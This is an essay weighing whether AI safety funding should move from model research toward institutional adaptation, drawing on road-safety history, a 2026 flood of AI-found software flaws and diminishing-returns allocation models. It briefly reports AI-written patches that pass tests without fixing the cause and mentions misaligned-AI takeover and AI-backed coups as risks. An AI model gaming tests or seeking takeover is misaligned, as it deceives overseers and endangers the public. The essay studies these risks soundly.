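American road deaths peaked at 55,600 in 1972 and had fallen to 39,254 by 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Americans drove about 2.6 times as far in 2024 as in 1972, so deaths per 100 million miles fell much more steeply, from 4.41 to 1.19.

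The totals alone don't show what caused this. Deaths per mile fell by about two thirds between 1970 and 2000, but they had also fallen by about two thirds between 1930 and 1960, before there were any federal safety standards for cars. The sharpest drop after 1970 came in 1974, when deaths fell by 16% although people drove only 2.5% less. The United States had adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour at the start of that year to save fuel during the oil crisis, so some of the lives saved may be due to a measure that wasn't designed for safety.

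Estimates for particular technologies are better evidence, because researchers can compare people who wore a seat belt in a crash with people who didn't. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports an estimate by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that vehicle safety technology had saved 613,501 lives by 2012, more than 330,000 of them through seat belts. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the benefits of the agency's standards from 1968 to 2019 at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion. NHTSA was evaluating standards it writes itself, but even if it overestimated the benefits tenfold, they would still exceed the costs.

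Changes to the car saved many of these lives, though. An airbag is more like a safeguard inside an AI model than like a better-prepared court, and a rule that makes manufacturers fit airbags is like developer governance. Seat belts needed changes to both cars and institutions. The federal government required them in cars by 1968, but no state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984, according to ABC17 News. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety* puts belt use at 91% around 2020, up from 66% thirty years earlier.

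Two British road safety measures are purer cases of institutional adaptation, because neither changed the car. Britain's road death rate per mile has fallen 22-fold since 1950, according to Our World in Data. Slashdot's *How Britain Built Some of the World's Safest Roads*, which summarizes that analysis, credits breath tests, introduced in 1967, with an 82% cut in deaths from drunk driving, and roundabouts with a two-thirds cut in fatal accidents. Attitudes to drunk driving presumably changed over the same years, so the tests may deserve only part of the credit. According to the ITF, an international transport body, recessions also reduced British road deaths by reducing traffic.

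Research seems to have helped as well. Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars caused an uproar in the industry and, according to ABC17 News, spurred the government to create its first road safety agencies. But by then everyone could see the problem, because more than 47,000 people a year were dying on American roads.

### Successes chosen in hindsight

Weyl and colleagues describe five occasions on which institutions adapted well to upheaval. One is the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. After the Depression and two world wars, they write, 44 nations agreed to fix their exchange rates and set up new bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Thirty years of very fast growth followed.

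Another example is Taiwan, where protesters occupied the legislature for three weeks in 2014 over a trade deal with China. A group of volunteer programmers called g0v helped defuse the crisis with software for public consultation. One tool, Pol.is, sorts people's opinions into clusters and finds statements that opposing groups both accept. The government later adopted these practices in a digital ministry.

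These cases show that institutions can adapt, but not how often they do. Someone looking for past successes could find five whether 90% of attempts succeed or only 1%. It is also hard to say how much the institutions contributed to the outcomes. Europe and Japan, for example, were rebuilding after 1945 and might have grown quickly under other monetary rules.

Weyl and colleagues also mention failures, such as the "smart cities" projects that officials, technologists and planners began in many places just over a decade ago. These projects were meant to use digital infrastructure to run urban services better, but most struggled to do so. According to Weyl and colleagues, experts from different fields often discover that they disagree about which problem they are solving, and experts committed to promoting a vision learn less from what goes wrong.

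India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, shows that an institution can adapt quickly and still harm the people who depend on it most. It covers more than 1.3 billion people and helped bring banking to hundreds of millions who had none. But when the system failed to recognize someone, that person could lose food rations or a pension, and this happened most to people in low-caste, tribal and migrant communities.

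### What maintainers are short of

Software security in 2026 is a better test of whether research speeds adaptation, because a new AI capability arrived on a known date and the institutions that had to respond left public records. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic also used its models to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Banks, telephone networks and utilities all run on it.

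By November 2 the models had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some without an independent check, and maintainers had released fixes for 629.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's lower count of 217 fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck counted entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the sharp tone of its analysis. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but even by that count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws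 reported to them.

The backlog of unfixed findings is growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of findings rose by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. The backlog has done little visible damage so far. Of 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two.

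More research will help clear the backlog only if maintainers lack knowledge, and they seem mainly to lack time. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, now receives roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

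*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that many open-source projects also lack reliable funding for upkeep. The same month, the Open Source Security Foundation called current funding models inadequate, according to *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026).

Companies with paid engineers have coped better than the volunteers. Anthropic reported in an early update that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic benefits from reporting good news about its own project, and a company can change its own code without asking anyone. But these firms used the same kind of AI that overwhelmed the volunteers, so staffing is more likely to explain the difference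 than information about flaws.

Some knowledge is missing, though. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Someone with expert knowledge of the code has to work out whether each report describes a real vulnerability.

AI can't yet repair software flaws on its own. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six complex flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but as long as skilled engineers have to check the patches,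 their time limits how many flaws anyone can fix.

Research could help teams do more with that time. Suppose a team has 60 hours a month for security and each report takes three hours. It can handle 20 reports, so if 70 arrive, the backlog grows by 50 a month. A study that finds a way to cut the time per report to two hours raises the team's capacity to 30. Doubling the staff raises it to 40, and doing both raises it to 60. In this example the study helps the larger team more, because it saves an hour on each report and the larger team handles more reports.

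Cornelißen's project gives some idea of what such research might study. It reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes this to checking every finding and attaching reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. The sample is very small and the maintainers may have been unusually responsive, but the result suggests that how people report a flaw affects whether anyone fixes it.

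The other is Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies that removes duplicate reports and sends the rest to maintainers in batches. By late June it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Maintainers may not accept every patch, so these numbers can't be compared with Anthropic's 629. They do suggest that organization and pooled staff can produce many repairs quickly.

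Bernardi and colleagues had recommended AI tools for finding and patching flaws in May 2024, almost two years before Glasswing began, but the maintainers were still short of staff when the reports arrived. Weyl and colleagues write that the constraint is "rarely the absence of good ideas". They think it is usually the lack of a way for different organizations to work together and of funders willing to wait for results. Another recommendation to pay maintainers would therefore add little. A trial of different ways to pay them might be useful if a funder had already agreed to adopt the one that produced the most fixes.

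### Plans made before a crisis

A common objection is that institutions change only after a crisis, whatever researchers have told them. The software case mostly supports this. According to Poireault, at least five industry efforts to deal with the flood of reports appeared between May and July 2026, and in July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate the reporting and repair of flaws. All of these came after the flood had begun. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* (2026), the open letter that launched one of the industry efforts, describes the danger as "the present condition" of the signatories' systems and not a future risk.

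Researchers can reply that a crisis creates the will to act but leaves no time to work out what to do, so officials use whatever plans already exist. For example, British and American officials spent more than two years drafting plans before the Bretton Woods conference. In Taiwan, the network that grew out of the 2014 protests later produced live maps showing where to find masks during the Covid pandemic.

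The clearest example of research paying off in this way is the advance market commitment, a promise by funders to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Economists developed the idea years before Covid to get companies to make vaccines for poor countries. Weyl and colleagues call such commitments transformative for Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up Covid vaccines. The economists' plan could fit many possible emergencies, so they didn't need to predict the pandemic.

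Tools made in advance can also help. Google's OSS-Fuzz has automatically tested important open-source projects since 2016, and Anthropic modeled its scanner for maintainers on it. The Atlantic Council argues that the most useful help for open-source projects will build on such long-standing efforts and existing organizations.

But people remember the plans that somebody used. Hundreds of others may have gone unused and uncited, so a handful of successes can't show how often officials use such plans. That rate can determine whether a plan is worth writing. Suppose a plan costs $500,000, there is a 10% chance that a relevant crisis occurs before it goes out of date, and using it would prevent $100 million in damage. If officials would use it one time in five, its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $2 million. If they would use it one time in fifty, the expected benefit is $200,000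 and the plan isn't worth writing.

The reply also assumes that people survive the crisis with the power to act on it. This is likely for most cyberattacks and many disease outbreaks, where small disasters tend to come before large ones. It is much less likely after a successful coup backed by automated forces. A plan to prevent such a coup helps only if a legislature adopts it beforehand, or if a failed attempt elsewhere frightens people enough to act.

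### Slow laws and short-lived findings

Even a good plan may arrive too late. Weyl and colleagues describe a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI capabilities grow exponentially while institutions move at their usual pace. He compared relying on those institutions to asking trees for military aid. If the sixteen-year delay with seat belts is a guide, his concern is justified, because AI has changed greatly in the past two years alone.

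How quickly a government can act depends partly on how many organizations it has to deal with. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models in 2026, the company disabled both models for every customer within hours. A similar order could not prepare thousands of courts and hospitals for AI that quickly.

Officials can also act faster when they don't need a new law. Gold Eagle, which the White House described as using the government's existing authorities and resources, launched about three months after Glasswing. Researchers worried about time might therefore look first at what agencies already have the power to do. For example, a health ministry could test its hospitals' backup systems this year, while a new liability law might take a decade.

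Another worry is that findings go out of date before anyone can use them. Mierczuk and colleagues began their tests in May 2026, and by November both OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models. A hospital using their results to decide whether to let AI patch its systems would need someone to repeat the tests. Research on an institution's own limits goes out of date more slowly. A study of how many security reports two volunteers can handle in a week will stay roughly right even if a different model writes the reports.

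Such findings may not apply elsewhere, however. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, wrote that answers about what adaptation to climate change can achieve are often "place-specific and very nuanced". If the same is true of adaptation to AI, a result from one country's benefits offices may be of little use in another, and researchers would have to do many local studies. By contrast, an interpretability researcher who discovers how a widely used model represents deception can publish the result once for everyone who uses that model.

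### Could adaptation encourage recklessness?

People who want to restrain AI may fear that preparing for its harms will make developers and governments less careful. There was a similar argument over climate policy. In 2007 Roger Pielke Jr., Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz published *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* in Nature. They wrote that policymakers had considered adaptation an important option in the 1980s, before it fell out of favor. According to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, they argued that building resilient societies would do more to secure people's future than cutting emissions alone.

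One of their reasons was that even a successful switch to clean energy would take decades to affect the climate, and storms would keep hitting cities in the meantime. The IPCC also described the literature on adaptation that year as less developed than the literature on mitigation, which means cutting emissions.

Some environmentalists, including former American vice-president Al Gore, had opposed adaptation to climate change because they thought it would take effort away from mitigation. In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke quotes Gore telling The Economist that he had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. In *LA Times on Adaptation*, Pielke (2008) called the belief that supporting adaptation must reduce support for mitigation one of the debate's most insidious assumptions.

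None of this shows that the assumption was false. Gore's reason was that poor countries needed help, which could be true even if adaptation did weaken efforts to cut emissions. To settle the question, researchers would have to find out whether voters who learn about flood defenses become less willing to pay for clean energy, or whether governments that spend more on adaptation cut emissions more slowly than similar governments that spend less.

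Suppose adaptation lowers the expected harm from a given set of AI systems from 100 units to 70. If developers respond by taking more risks, total harm exceeds the original 100 only if the added risk raises it by more than 43% (100 / 70 = 1.43). A smaller increase would cancel only part of the benefit. Similarly, drivers with seat belts may have driven a little faster, but deaths per mile kept falling.

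The danger also depends on whose behavior would change. An AI company that is racing its rivals probably pays little attention to whether hospitals have generators, so better generators are unlikely to make it more reckless. But a government might pay attention. If ministers believe, perhaps wrongly, that the power grid can survive an AI-assisted attack, they may approve a model they would otherwise have delayed.

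Adapting to AI that people already have carries less of this risk. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and protecting the power grid from that model gives no one a new reason to build it. Preparing for systems that don't exist yet is more open to abuse, since a company could cite the preparations as a reason to build those systems.

A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring preparation before release. For example, it might let a company widen access to a new flaw-finding model only as maintainers clear the reports from the previous one. Anthropic restricted access to its model at first, but the extra time didn't prevent a backlog. The regulator would also need to decide who pays the maintainers.

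## How much risk a shift of resources would remove

The third premise of the argument for rebalancing is that the next unit of money or labor would remove more risk in research on institutions than in research on models. Even if this is true today, it doesn't establish how many resources to shift, because each extra dollar for research on institutions probably removes less risk than the one before, and each further dollar taken from research on models gives up more risk reduction.

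### The best split when returns diminish

Let x_M be spending on research on AI models and x_I spending on research on institutions. One simple formula for the risk that both remove together is

b_M ln(x_M) + b_I ln(x_I).

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of spending on institutions removes the same amount of risk, 0.69 × b_I. The two b's describe how strongly each kind of risk responds to research. Nobody has measured either, so the numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

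One more unit of spending reduces risk by b_I / x_I if it goes to institutions and by b_M / x_M if it goes to models. Moving money from models to institutions therefore reduces total risk as long as b_I / x_I is larger than b_M / x_M. The two are equal at the best split, which gives institutions a share of b_I / (b_M + b_I) of total spending.

Suppose the field has 100 units to spend, b_M = 9 and b_I = 1. The best share for research on institutions is then 10%. If it now gets 2%, the next unit spent there reduces risk by 0.5, compared with 0.09 for research on models. The table shows the effect of moving money from models to institutions, starting from that 2%.

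| New share for institutions | Risk removed by institutional research | Risk added by cutting research on models | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 1.61 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 2.30 | 1.83 | 0.48 |
| 30% | 2.71 | 3.03 | −0.32 |

(The net figures come from unrounded numbers.) A share of about 26% does no better than 2%, and larger shares do worse. Evidence that 2% is too low therefore doesn't show that 30% would be an improvement.

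A 2% share for institutional research is right only if b_I is about 2% of b_I + b_M, for example if b_I = 0.2 and b_M = 9.8. Moving to 10% would then raise risk by 0.51. Some increase above 2% is justified if doubling institutional research removes more than 1/49 as much risk as doubling research on models. That condition seems easy to meet, but it assumes that returns are logarithmic and that the 2% includes all the relevant work.

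Cotton-Barratt (2015) makes the case for logarithms in *The law of logarithmic returns* and applies the rule to research, lobbying and industrial innovation. A field might have ten problems that take a month each, ten that take ten months and ten that take a hundred. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten problems take 10 months of work in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each roughly tenfold increase in effort brings the same added benefit.

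Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can be inaccurate at the beginning or end of a field, and research on how institutions adapt to AI may well be near its beginning. The formula is certainly wrong at zero spending, where it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable.

### What neglect says about the next dollar

Many funders who try to do the most good with their money use a similar calculation, the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at what became Open Philanthropy, and Cotton-Barratt later gave it formal definitions:

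- Importance is the good done for each percent of a problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar or person increases those resources.

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done by one more dollar or person. In the formula above, importance and tractability together make up b, and neglectedness is 1 / x. One more unit of spending on institutions raises their budget by half if they have two units, but the same unit raises a budget of 98 by only about 1%.

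A small budget can also be a sign that b is small. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* considers donors who share the same values, know the facts and always fund whatever does the most good with the next dollar. They would move money until the next dollar did equal good in every cause they funded. The causes with no money would then be the worst ones, so neglect would be a reason not to fund a cause.

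Real donors know less than that, but they know something. The essay recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to their value. Research on institutions may be one of these, since training programs that select for Python skills and a preference for quick results would keep people from studying the courts even if that work were very valuable. But some funders think institutions can wait until researchers have aligned AI. If they are right, the low spending reflects a low b_I.

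*ITN 201* describes a mistake that is easy to make here. Someone estimates the importance of improving institutional decision-making by imagining saner institutions everywhere, then measures neglect by counting only the people who use that label for their work, which leaves out everyone else who makes institutions saner. Comparing the whole benefit of well-prepared courts and employment offices with 27 conference papers would be the same mistake.

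Ignoring work done outside the safety field can change the answer completely. Suppose the field has 100 units of work to allocate, and economists and lawyers outside it already do 8 units of relevant work on institutions. If institutions should get 10% of the combined 108 units, or 10.8, the safety field should supply only 2.8 units instead of 10. If outsiders do more than about 11 units, it should supply none.

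Outside work on models, by contrast, raises the share of its budget that the safety field should spend on institutions. If AI companies spend another 100 units on models for commercial reasons and outsiders do nothing on institutions, the best institutional total is 10% of 200, or 20 units. The safety field should then supply all 20, which is a fifth of its own budget. It would help to agree on whose work the x's include before arguing over the b's.

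*ITN 201* also warns against making a cause look better by widening it. Adding a very important but nearly hopeless problem raises the importance of the whole cause, even though the next dollar still goes to the same project. This mistake is easy to make with a category as broad as "institutions". If b_I is high mainly because good rules for automated armies could prevent a coup, that is no reason to fund a study of disability claims.

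### When returns are not smooth

Some work achieves nothing until enough of it is done. A bill with 49% of the votes fails just as one with 10% does, so a campaign's early spending may buy no change in the law. *Against neglectedness* argues more generally that the framework doesn't fit causes in which little good happens until somebody combines all the pieces. An essay from the Global Priorities Project argues mathematically that if a task includes a fixed amount of unavoidable work, returns aren't even approximately logarithmic until that work is done.

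Suppose institutional research removes no risk below 5 units of spending, and ln(x_I / 5) above that. Raising its share from 2% to 4% then gains nothing and loses 0.19 through reduced research on models. Raising it to 10% gains 0.69 but loses 0.77, so the move that gained 0.84 in the original example now produces a small net loss. Under this assumption, the field would do best to spend nothing on institutions.

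Returns can also diminish more slowly than the formula assumes. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard, where each dollar spent on hauling removes about the same amount. Paying engineers to work through a backlog of software flaws may be similar, since the thousandth hour can fix about as many flaws as the first. A funder who found such a problem would have less reason to stop early. But this pattern fits carrying out a known remedy better than it fits research.

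### When one problem depends on the other

The formula also adds the two benefits as if they were independent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that AI agents trained for alignment can still cause harm collectively, and that rare failures can add up across a society. The paper calls for spending now on resilient institutions.

If avoiding catastrophe requires both aligned models and prepared institutions, succeeding at only one is not enough. Suppose models have an 80% chance of being aligned in time, institutions have a 20% chance of being ready, and the two are independent. The chance of getting both is 16%. Adding ten percentage points to the institutions' chance would raise it to 24%, while adding ten to alignment would raise it only to 18%. If the chances were reversed, adding ten points to alignment would help more. Someone who is pessimistic about alignment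 could therefore accept everything in the paper and still want to work on models.

This dependence doesn't always change the best split. If each chance of success is proportional to x raised to the power b, the logarithm of their product is the original formula plus a constant, so the best share for institutions is still b_I / (b_M + b_I).

For misuse, better technical safeguards make improving institutions less urgent, and vice versa. Bengio and colleagues describe resilience as an extra layer of defense, because technical safeguards may fail once a model is in use. If safeguards stop 90% of attackers and institutions stop half of the rest, 5% succeed. Improving institutions so that they stop 60% of the rest lowers this to 4%. If safeguards stopped only half of all attackers, the same improvement would lower the success rate from 25% to 20%, a gain five times as large. The public availability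 of models without working safeguards would therefore be a reason to spend more on institutions.

### Moving people and adding money

So far, each unit of resources moved out of research on models has counted as a full unit of research on institutions. That is plausible for uncommitted money but not for people. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for research on topics it had chosen. He found that it took substantial funding to get a scientist to change direction even slightly.

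Similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the size of the budget. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity is roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. A machine learning researcher would have to move much further from their earlier work to become a labor economist. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants appeared to be more productive, perhaps by enough to more than offset the extra cost.

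If researchers who switch are only a quarter as productive in their new subject, moving 8 units of them adds 2 units of work on institutions. This removes 0.69 of risk, but the loss of their previous work adds 0.77. Moving about 2.6 units would reduce risk the most, though only by a tiny amount.

New money is much more promising. Suppose a funder has 8 new units to spend and can hire economists and lawyers at full productivity. Spending all 8 on institutions would remove 1.61 of risk, compared with 0.71 if they all went to models, and nobody would have to leave a job they are good at. Since safety funding is growing quickly, funders could raise the institutional share while still expanding research on models.

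### How much to spend in total

The most careful attempt to work out the right overall budget is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The paper starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per person.

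How much society should spend on safety also depends on how much that spending reduces risk. Jones shows that the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three things: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the remaining risk, and the value of a life in years of consumption. With cautious values, the ratio is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

The full calculation gives larger numbers. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could eliminate up to half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. When Jones drew the uncertain values at random 10 million times, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in the third of runs where the risk was small or spending did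 little to reduce it.

In Jones's model, society may do best to spend nothing because the first dollar has a limited effect, unlike the first dollar in the logarithmic formula. The best amount to spend therefore depends heavily on the shape of the returns. Spending nothing on research on institutions could also be best if that research rarely changes what institutions do.

Jones assumes how effective spending is rather than estimating it from data. He also treats all spending against AI risk as a single budget, so his result can't show how to divide money between research on AI models and research on institutions. If he is right that society spends far too little, though, both kinds of research should grow, and the total amount spent matters more than how it is divided.

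### What anyone knows about the b's

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, faced the same gap when modeling how fast companies should develop AI. Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard", where hazard means the monthly chance of catastrophe. In one scenario, safety research has 30 months to make the final AI system about 57 times less dangerous. This takes at least 17 months if research is as productive as Gan assumes. At half that productivity, it would take 34 months and the plan would fail.

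*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The 75% and 25% starting points are assumptions, and the calculation does not account for courts or employment offices.

There is even less evidence for estimating b_I. Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested", although they say that research on disasters, climate and health suggests such measures can reduce vulnerability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gave resilience more prominence as incidents of misuse and malfunction grew, so its contributors presumably think b_I is above zero, but a list of priorities doesn't show how much to spend on each.

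Surveys of experts could in principle fill the gap. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. Tractability meant that another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey ranked the areas by the product of the two scores, and six of the top ten were about improving tests for dangerous capabilities.

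O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance and work on society out of their survey, so it can't be used to compare work on institutions with work on models. Its ranking of technical areas is also unreliable, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and the importance score of the top area, which concerns how abilities emerge as models grow, comes from three of them. Respondents thought that eight areas, including some attempts to understand models deeply, were very important but that $10 million wouldn't achieve much in them. Work on institutions is evidently not the only kind that needs large sums before it produces results.

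An older poll, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, asked 107 people in late 2022 how they would feel about funding 53 goals. It compared goals within governance, so it can't settle the split either.

The most relevant evidence comes from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked them in February whether their community should put more or fewer resources into addressing various risks, on a scale from −2 to +2. Takeover by people using AI scored +0.78, and takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest.

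Like premise 3, these answers are about the next dollar, and they come from a group with good reason to value technical work. But one commenter complained that the organizers had invited people who already shared a set of views and had recommended memos promoting work on AI-enabled takeover. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The question was also ambiguous. Some people may have wanted everything to grow, while others may have divided a fixed budget and so had to give something a negative score.

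Respondents who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned toward spending more on the risk of misaligned takeover, and those who expected this later leaned toward spending less. So even within this group, the value of b_M seems to depend on a forecast of when AI will reach that level.

The survey supports moving money away from technical research more clearly than moving it to institutional adaptation, because advocacy and corporate campaigns mostly aim to change what governments and companies do about AI development, and "policy and governance" includes developer governance. Even if every respondent was right about the direction of the shift, readers can't tell from a score of +0.78 whether the institutional share should be 4% or 30%.

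A funder who doesn't know the b's can still limit the damage from a bad guess. In the original example, going from 2% to 4% brings 60% of the benefit of going to 10%. If b_I is actually 0.2 and b_M is 9.8, going to 4% raises risk by only 0.06, compared with 0.51 for going to 10%. This favors a small increase, unless work on institutions achieves little below some threshold of funding. In that case, it would be better to concentrate the money on one problem, for example by running a trial in enough benefits offices to give a clear result, than to spread it across every institution that AI might affect.
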